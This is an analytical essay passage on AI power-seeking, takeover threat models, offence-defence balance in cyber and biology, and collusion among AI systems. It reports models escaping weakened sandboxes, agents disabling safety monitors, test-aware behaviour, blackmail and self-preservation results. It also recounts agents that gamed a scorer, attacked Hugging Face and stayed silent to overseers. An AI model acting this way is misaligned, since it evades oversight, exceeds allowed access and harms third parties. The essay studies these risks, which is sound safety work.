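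Anthropic's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 measured something closer to power-seeking. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

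| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by only about four scenarios, which means very little, but the fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. Extra access would have helped Mythos 5.2 with most of these tasks, yet it nearly always left the task unsolved rather than use that access. According to the argument for power-seeking, this kind of restraint will be hard to get.

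Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But a few months earlier, with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model reportedly showed more deception than earlier models in internal tests.

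### Models that suspect a test

Low rates are reassuring only if models behave the same way outside tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and breaks the rules in 1% of those. In the other 10%, it suspects nothing and breaks the rules 20% of the time. Testers would measure an overall rate of 2.9%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 20%.

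Researchers can check whether suspecting a test improves a model's behaviour by comparing runs in which it mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned one in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results show no sign that suspicion improved its behaviour, but 20 runs are too few to tell, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

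Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic found four incidents in which a partner's testers told Claude during cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it access to the open internet. These cases provide little evidence about whether Claude would knowingly attack real organisations, but they show that a model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can be dangerous in itself. A model that suspects tests everywhere will make that mistake more often.

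### Reasoning, habit or imitation

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. A model may infer from its task that it needs more access or has to stay switched on, as instrumental convergence predicts. It may have a habit of pushing past obstacles because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, without any reasoning about power. Or it may imitate human text, in which AIs usually resist being shut down.

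Changing one feature of a test at a time should help to tell these apart. The table gives roughly what each reading predicts.

| Change | Reasoning from the task | Rewarded habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power no longer helps with the task | The behaviour stops | It continues where the situation resembles training | It continues if the scene still reads like a story |
| The AI has a new name, or the plot is less dramatic | Little change | Little change | A large change |
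| The model has more training that rewards finished tasks | It increases if planning improves | It increases if obstacles were common in training | Little change |

The shutdown experiments fit the first reading best, because models resisted while they had problems left to solve and complied once they had finished. The blackmail results fit imitation better, since the AI's name and unrelated stories made such a difference. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. One of OpenAI's September cases may also be imitation. An unreleased model wrote in a note to itself that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", which sounds very like the prompts people post online to get chatbots to ignore their rules.

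There is less direct evidence about habits. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for them in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published versions from many stages of its training. The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks, which covered things like evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI model judged whether each answer showed power-seeking reasoning. It found such reasoning in 25% of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38% after it had also learned which of two answers people prefer. The next stage of training rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The share rose to 46% early in this stage but had fallen to 12% by the end.

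So rewards didn't make this model steadily more inclined to seek power. But this is one model family, and the test measured what the model wrote rather than what it did. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. Rewards for correct maths may also teach different habits from rewards for long jobs, where an agent often has to get past obstacles. Still, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude's behaviour in their tests kept improving during reward training, which is further evidence against the habit reading, at least for blackmail.

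Habit remains a plausible explanation for the October incidents. An agent that has earned rewards for completing coding jobs might learn to treat anything unusual in the code as clutter. OpenAI could test this by giving agents the same job with two kinds of monitor, one that slows the work down and one that doesn't affect it. Agents that remove only the first probably do so because it gets in the way of the job. If they remove both, habit or a tendency to avoid monitoring is more likely. Developers can also produce a model with bad habits on purpose. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic did this to see how badly the model would behave, but this doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same result.

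A model might also value survival for its own sake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for this in logically inconsistent decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system but object when it is the outdated system, a difference its task wouldn't explain. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer models are much less averse to retirement than older ones, but suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. Models' statements about retirement are weak evidence either way, because training shapes what they say about themselves.

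If the behaviour is imitation, better training data may be enough to correct it. If it is a habit, it should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, so developers have some idea where to look. Reasoning from the task is the most worrying of the three readings, because it can produce new behaviour in situations nobody prepared for, and the reasoning should improve as models get better at planning. The readings can also combine, since a model that reasons about its task may get the idea of blackmail from a novel in its training data.

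### How far this is from lasting power

Most of these agents were trying to remove an obstacle to finishing a task. Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover include caring about results far enough in the future for a takeover to help achieve them, and a set of maths problems gives a model no reason to care that far ahead. The blackmail scenario comes closer to meeting this condition because the model had a continuing role to protect, but the researchers had told it to think about its long-term goals.

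There is less evidence about whether AI systems seek resources than about whether they seek access or resist shutdown. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* mentions a system built to do scientific research that tried to edit the code limiting its running time. The organization, which advises people to work on these risks, calls this and similar incidents relatively minor and thinks dangerous power-seeking would also require long-term goals and much greater abilities.

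Thorstad thinks the gap is wider than that. To support fears of catastrophe, the evidence would have to show that models resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause one. A catastrophe would ruin most of the things a model might care about, so a model that finishes its maths problems against instructions might still stop if carrying on would be catastrophic. The blackmail tests weaken this argument a little, because models there seriously harmed a (fictional) person in order to carry on, though that harm is far smaller than disempowering everyone.

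The tasks were also short, so the results offer little reassurance about a system that runs a company for ten years. Researchers would learn more by giving agents jobs that last months, with chances to gather money or access they don't yet need, and checking whether they keep it after the job is done.

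## Whether defenders could match an attacker

Even if most AI systems respect their limits, one that doesn't could still be dangerous, and people would need something able to stop it. A defender would have to be at least nearly as capable as the attacker, and defence would have to be affordable. A defender as capable as its opponent can still lose if an attack costs a few dollars and preventing it costs thousands. If LeCun is right that specialised machines beat general ones, the first condition would be easier to meet, but defence would still have to be affordable.

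### How large a lead would be decisive?

Being the best system isn't enough for a decisive advantage, because the others may resist together. Suppose there are ten systems, and nine each have a strength of 1. If strengths add up, the tenth would need a strength of more than 9 to overcome the other nine together. If only two of them noticed the attack in time to resist, it would need only more than 2. So a smaller lead is enough when the others are slow to notice and respond.

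An attacker's lead could be in numbers or resources rather than intelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together. Between rival AI systems, one with a million copies running might also overwhelm an equally intelligent one with a thousand.

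Bengio worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and trains it with the data and computing power that companies already have, producing a system far more intelligent than people or any other AI. The discoverer wouldn't need to build new data centres first, so competitors might have little warning. Bengio writes that the people in charge of such a system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". Even if thousands of well-designed defenders existed, they might all be too weak. Bengio thinks society would have a chance to adapt if AI's intelligence grew slowly enough.

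### How close the leading systems are

In the spring of 2026, the leading developers' models had similar hacking ability. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. About three weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest set of tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. The institute concluded that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

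In July AISI found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, downloadable models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

A gap of a few months matters more when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a system seven months behind could reliably complete tasks only about 36% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to three months, the figure would be 20%. Newer models have exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI warns that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps.

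AI models' ability to attack networks can change a lot in a few months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the simulated company network. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

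The difference between Sol and the first Astra model looks smaller on a wider range of problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category. Zero Energy happened to be too hard for one model and not for the next. A defender one version behind could therefore be fairly close to its opponent on average and still lose every time on the task that matters. It could lose this way after a much smaller jump in capability than the one Bengio fears.

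Public comparisons also leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Partners such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation could use the model to look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool, but other organisations had to defend themselves with weaker models. If an unreleased model were itself the attacker, it might have a lead over defenders' models that nobody outside the company had measured.

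The head start is also short. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027. After that, developers could no longer keep those abilities from attackers by restricting their own models.

### Why a safe defender may be slower

An attacker can break the law, and a defender working for a company or government generally can't. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider this a basic disadvantage for defenders. A rogue system could copy itself to any server it broke into, and hire people with stolen money. A defender owned by a security firm could protect its clients' computers but would have few legal options on anyone else's. An AI police force could do more, but only after someone broke the law and only in its own country.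 An AI army could act abroad but might start a war.

The owner of the dangerous system may not cooperate. Barten and Martin point out that some owners might want their AI to take over because they think it would run the world better, while others might not believe it was a threat. If the system gained control by persuasion, without breaking any law, an AI police force would have no grounds to intervene. Governments could give defenders wider powers, but those powers might endanger people or make their lives worse.

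Defenders have some legal advantages as well. They can raise money openly, ask the authorities for help and tell the public what is happening. A defender could ask a data centre to disconnect a machine, while the attacker would have to break in or deceive someone to do the same. It isn't clear which side gains more overall, and it probably depends on whether the attacker has to stay hidden.

Precautions against misuse can slow defenders too. OpenAI requires separate verification before people can use GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The rule is sensible, but a company that applies only after an attack has begun may lose time, as Hugging Face did when safety filters blocked its investigation.

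Human approval can take even longer. Suppose a defender detects an intruder at six on Friday evening but may not disconnect any machines until a manager agrees at nine on Monday morning. The intruder has 63 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. At that speed, the intruder could gain control of four such networks one after another before anyone responded. The defender could act at once if people let it disconnect machines without asking, but they would then have to trust that it wasn't misaligned.

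### How good systems might fail to stop bad ones

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful and well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is needed. Some dangers may be impossible to stop once a bad AGI exists, so a defender would have to prevent anyone from building one.

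Byrnes doubts that better cyber security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining, drastic options are to forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI, to rely on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction, or to build an enormous defence system after a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks that people are unlikely to carry out any of these and that doing so imperfectly could be disastrous. The second option would also remove one of the main safeguards against a bad defender, the ability of people to correct it.

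Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Herd hopes that whoever first controls an aligned AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, enforce it with that AGI and share the benefits widely. The defender would then not have to win many contests, because rival AGIs would never be built. But enforcing the moratorium would require something close to a decisive advantage, so Herd's plan depends on the same kind of lead that Bengio fears, and on the right people having it.

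Byrnes's argument is most convincing when one successful attack would be irreversible. If people can recover from most attacks, a defender can fail to stop some of them without losing control of the world. The way an attacker would try to take over therefore matters, and Barten and Martin describe two routes.

On the slower route, an AI system becomes a normal part of the economy and perhaps of government while hiding its aims. It gains influence over factories and other physical resources, and attacks only when it expects to win. Defenders might have years to notice, but most of what the system did could be legal and profitable. On the faster route, which Barten and Martin call a "blitz", a system escapes from its developer and immediately attacks power supplies, banks or communications, or blackmails people to gain resources.

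A blitz might come from a system that is unlikely to win. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's conditions, a system that valued its job at 90 needed about a 95% chance of success before a takeover made sense. If its developers were about to replace it, carrying on might be worth only 5, and a chance of a little over 5% would be enough. This makes such systems harder to deter, but it also means that the first attackers may be fairly weak, which would give people a warning.

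Barten and Martin recommend several overlapping defences, including protecting targets such as computer networks and power grids, watching for new diseases, testing and monitoring AI systems, and helping officials make good decisions quickly. Their example is a fictional logistics system, LogiCore-7, that passes its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself onto other machines. Security software detects odd network traffic, a separate monitor detects that the system is using too much computing power, and people isolate it in time. The story illustrates how one defence can make up for the failure of another, but it isn't evidence that this would happen, because Barten and Martin chose what each monitor would detect.

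They also describe a limit to such defences, which they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defences everywhere else won't help. This is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether any one area would be enough. Control of one company's network clearly wouldn't be, but control of a country's nuclear weapons might be.

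Barten and Martin conclude that the offence-defence balance is uncertain, and that the danger could remain even if researchers solved alignment. In a comment on their article, Herd suggests that such defences could work against AGI but not against a system that plans and invents at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide only months or years of extra safety.

### Stopping a hundred attempts

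Defenders usually have to protect many weak points, whereas an attacker may need only one. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and 100 attempts take place. The chance that it stops all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A defense that stops nearly every attack can still be almost certain to fail against an AI that keeps attacking. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of stopping them all is about one in 23,000.

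The result changes greatly if the defence does more than block each attempt. In the table, "one layer" means a defence that stops 99% of attempts.

| Defence against 100 possible attempts | Chance that none does lasting harm |
|---|---|
| One layer | 37% |
| Two independent layers | 99% |
| Two layers with a shared flaw that 1 attempt in 200 exploits | 60% |
| One layer, with a team that contains 80% of successful break-ins | 82% |
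| One layer, with a 1 in 10 chance that a blocked attempt leads to the attacker's capture | 91% |
| One layer, with punishment that deters 90 of the attempts | 90% |

Two layers do so well because an attacker has to beat both, which happens only once in 10,000 attempts. As with the identical protectors, most of that benefit disappears if both layers share a flaw.

Detection can help in two ways. A team that notices a break-in may be able to contain it before it does serious damage. Catching an attacker after a *failed* attempt prevents all its later attempts. In the table, the attacker usually gets caught before it succeeds, even though nine out of ten failures bring no consequences.

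Punishment deters an attacker by making failure worse for it. Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the attacker loses nothing when it fails, an attempt is worth 1 on average, so it keeps trying. If it loses 2, an attempt is worth about −1, and it does better to stop. But a system that can copy itself may lose very little when someone deletes one copy. To deter it, people would have to threaten all its copies, or something else it cares about. Punishment also won't deter a system that expects its developers to delete it anyway.

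Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from its failures and an attack that works once will often work again. In Zero Energy, luck seems to have mattered very little, since one model always failed and the other two always succeeded. A defence that stops 99% of attempts by this year's models might stop hardly any attempts by next year's models.

### What cyber security shows so far

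Cyber security is the best available test of these arguments because it provides actual prices and success rates. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyberattack test, with the security company SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run found a complete path in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50.

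Defence can be cheap as well. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* (2025) gives the cost as $152 per repair, slightly less than the $168 that a typical takeover of Zero Energy cost. Preventing one takeover may take a thousand repairs, which would cost $152,000 at that price. But a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so if 10,000 organisations shared the bill, each would pay about $15.

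Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, so the test covered the first layer in the table but not the team that contains break-ins. AISI had also switched off an important Windows safeguard for technical reasons, and the models' own safeguards against hacking were off too. Haigh says the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection would help only if defenders reacted in time. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

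Finding software flaws is now much easier than repairing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running record of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had released repairs for 629, or about 12% of those reported. The main bottleneck is that people have to check the findings. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams also considers human capacity the main constraint, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

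VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. It counts only 217 repairs, and notes that the total rose by 15 in about two months while the number of findings rose by 11,813. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its article by advertising its own products.

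Even 12% probably understates how well the defenders are doing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some were false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Still, the backlog is a serious problem if attackers will have similar models in 2027, because defenders would have spent much of their head start finding flaws rather than fixing them.

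Attackers haven't used most of the new flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws published in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, but that the share attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually useful to attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that, for now, the most advanced models probably help defenders more than attackers.

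That conclusion is reasonable for the first half of 2026, but if the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total grows, the number they exploit will grow too. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, which counts more narrowly, found that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. The recent share may also rise, because in the first half of the year the first known attack typically came 80 days after a flaw's publication.

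Google suspects that most of the increase comes from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to study the repairs. A repair shows attackers what was wrong, so it can put anyone who doesn't install it quickly at greater risk. An AI system found one flaw in remote-access software, and attackers used it within four days of its publication. Organisations took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to data from the security company Synack in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). The NCSC now tells organisations to repair exposed systems within hours.

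However, these figures are weak evidence about a contest between AI systems. In Zero Energy, an AI attacked a network that had no active defence. In Anthropic's ledger, an AI looked for flaws on behalf of people who then struggled to keep up with what it found. The figures for exploited flaws mostly reflect human criminals, who want money and have limited time. If they use only 1.4% of flaws because they don't need or can't manage more, that share would be a poor guide to how many a machine would exploit if it could try them all.

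A better test would have one AI system attack a realistic network while another defended it. Researchers could give both the same budget, then double the attacker's and see how much more the defender needed to keep the same chance of winning. They could also replace the defender with a model six months older to measure directly how much of a lead an attacker needs. Britain may soon have a suitable defender to test in Cyber Shield, a planned national AI system that would find flaws in old computer systems and coordinate repairs, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*.

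### Why biological threats are harder

Barten and Martin judge that attackers currently have a moderate advantage in cyber security and a strong one in biology, though they call these ratings speculative. One reason for the difference is that it is easier to recover from a cyber attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, and a business can restore a damaged machine from a backup. A vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and distribute, and it can't bring back people who have already died. A disease also spreads by itself after its release, so it is far harder to contain once defences have failed.

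AI could speed up the detection of new diseases and the design of vaccines. Barten and Martin mention vaccines that would spread from person to person, but it is unclear whether these would be legal or whether people would accept them. Defenders may do better by acting earlier, because an AI system would need a laboratory, materials and probably human helpers to make a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse suspicious requests. If an attacker had to pass four independent checks with an even chance at each, about 6% of attempts would get through.

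Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for downloadable protein models, but that further training might undo it. An AI system seeking lasting control would have reason to avoid a pandemic, at least while it needed people to run its power stations and make its chips.

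## Whether rival systems would oppose each other or join forces

Dangerous AI systems that want the same resources could work together to take them, just as two burglars can rob a house together. Instrumental convergence seems to give such systems a reason to oppose each other, because they can't all have the same resources, but it doesn't rule out cooperation. So if people can't be sure that defenders would match an attacker, they also can't count on dangerous systems to get in one another's way.

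### Contested resources and opposed goals

Suppose that of 100 units of electricity, humans use 60 and two AI systems, A and B, use 20 each. Suppose also that any two of the three could overpower the third. The table gives four possible outcomes, with invented figures. The last column applies only if A uses each unit to make a paperclip and B uses each unit to destroy one.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Humans get | Change in the number of paperclips |
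|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their share | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| A and B fight, wasting 20 units | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| A and B take the humans' share | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A helps humans take B's share | 30 | 0 | 70 | +30 |

Suppose one AI system makes paperclips and another computes digits of pi. Each gets 10 units of resources if they fight and 50 if they divide the humans' share, so they have a reason to bargain.

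Now suppose B's only goal is to have as few paperclips as possible. Dividing the humans' share no longer helps either system, because B would destroy every extra paperclip A made. When two systems' final goals are exact opposites, no bargain can appeal to both.

This holds even for gambles. Suppose humans are about to switch off two systems, which could instead resist together and then toss a coin for all the electricity. The paperclip maker and the pi program would each get 50 units on average instead of nothing, so both would accept. If the systems were the paperclip maker and the paperclip destroyer, the number of paperclips would be equally likely to rise or fall by 100. The average change would be zero, the same as if both were switched off, so neither would have anything to gain from the deal.

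Goals this precisely opposed are probably rare. Two companies' systems may serve different customers, but their goals usually aren't exact opposites. People could try to build systems with opposite goals, but if the goals were even slightly short of exact opposites, bargains would become possible again. For example, if both paperclip systems also cared a little about staying switched on, they could agree to protect each other from shutdown.

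The last row of the table shows that A could also side with humans. It would get only 30 units that way, but humans could raise their offer to 51 and keep 49, which is much better than nothing. B could then offer A 60. Because any two of the three can take everything, whoever is left out can always improve on the last offer. We therefore can't tell from the payoffs whether the machines would combine against people.

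Much depends on whose promises A can believe. Suppose there is some chance that B would betray A after their victory and leave it with nothing. Joining B for a promised 50 units is better than keeping 20 as long as the chance of betrayal is below 60%. If humans reliably offer 30, joining B is better only if that chance is below 40%. (Promises are harder to believe when one side expects to become much stronger, a problem that also affects arms races.)

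In a 2025 report, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion (cited in Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, *Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). Roughly, agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, and come into conflict when their goals differ. Anyone who relies on rival systems to protect people needs some conflict between them, and has to hope that it doesn't turn into collusion.

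### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can make collusion fail by choosing how AI systems work together. He was answering a common claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, making many no safer than one. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his list of paired conditions that affect whether AI systems collude.

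| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that one defector can ruin |
| Similar systems with a shared history | Diverse systems, some with opposing jobs |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can't observe |
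| Common knowledge of the situation | Little knowledge of the situation |

A government that wants a design for a power station could ask several AI systems for proposals and several others to look for faults, without letting the critics communicate. Each critic would answer once, with no memory of earlier jobs. A dangerous design would get through only if every critic that noticed the danger kept quiet about it. Drexler thinks engineers would want much of this arrangement anyway, because independent proposals and criticism produce better answers.

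The critics here are defenders, so Drexler's argument doesn't show that rivals would oppose each other. He also claims only that *some* arrangements of untrustworthy systems would resist collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him.

The more systems a plot depends on, the more confident each must be in every other. Suppose 20 systems could hide a dangerous flaw from people. If all of them keep quiet, each gains 10. If any system reports the flaw, it gets 0 and those that kept quiet lose 10. A system should join the plot only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all 19 others will keep quiet. If it judges each of them separately, it has to be about 96% sure of each one, since 0.964¹⁹ ≈ 0.5. With only one other system, it would need to be just 50% sure.

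Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that very capable systems would be sure enough of one another to cooperate. If 20 systems much more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is hubris to think people could design a situation in which they don't. They might not even have to communicate. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

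In Yudkowsky's view, people couldn't join this kind of agreement because they can't understand the systems' reasoning well enough to tell which ones would keep their promises. In the electricity example, that would make a deal between A and B more reliable than one between A and humans. He allowed that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought building them would take far more control over AI goals than current training methods provide.

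Yudkowsky also accepted that people could probably get weaker systems not to cooperate, but asked what those systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems limited to tasks such as engineering design, planning and mock attacks could help people strengthen the world's defences before stronger systems arrived. He argued that the defenders would move first and could gather as many resources as they needed.

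Yudkowsky also worried that AI systems looking for deception in one another would have to think about minds, opponents and lies. He would rather a system never learned to think about these.

Drexler seems right that collusion isn't inevitable, because it depends on facts about the systems that people can partly control. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest when there are only a few superintelligent systems and they understand one another very well. It is weaker if some of the systems care about people, because those systems would have a reason to report a plot to collude even if the others could predict that they would.

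Copies are a problem for Drexler's approach, just as three identical protectors were no better than one. If all 20 systems run the same model and see the same evidence, they will probably all make the same decision about whether to report the flaw. Drexler suggests treating copies as a single source of information for some purposes, but companies often run thousands of copies of their best model.

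### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what many copies can do together. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour for six days, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

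On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimated that about 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way.

One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

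The agents' main aim was to make the test's scoring program pass them on tasks they couldn't do. They soon worked out the expected answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated within a day or so without attacking anyone. Instead they began large joint projects to deceive the scorer, and came to think that data held by Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked.

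About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board while it was growing, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes had ethical doubts, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reportedly refused completely after identifying another agent's actions as malicious.

None of the agents told anyone outside the group about it. A search of about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans. Some of these agents thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

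If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents weren't making independent decisions. Either explanation weakens the case for expecting a large group to contain a whistleblower simply because it is large.

### Loyalty or self-interest?

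Most of the agents had self-interested reasons to join. The investigators used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping others or returning favours, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. This looks more like a bargain among systems with a common problem than an alliance against people.

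However, some agents also made sacrifices for the group. Several projects needed an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing, and coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters mostly approached agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. One volunteer had much of its budget left, but decided that its prospects were already close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational. Many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they had little to lose.

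That explanation doesn't cover everything, because agents often shared discoveries that were of no further use to themselves, and few seemed to use others' work without contributing. One of OpenAI's researchers noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Perhaps they treated requests from the message board as they might a legitimate assignment from a colleague.

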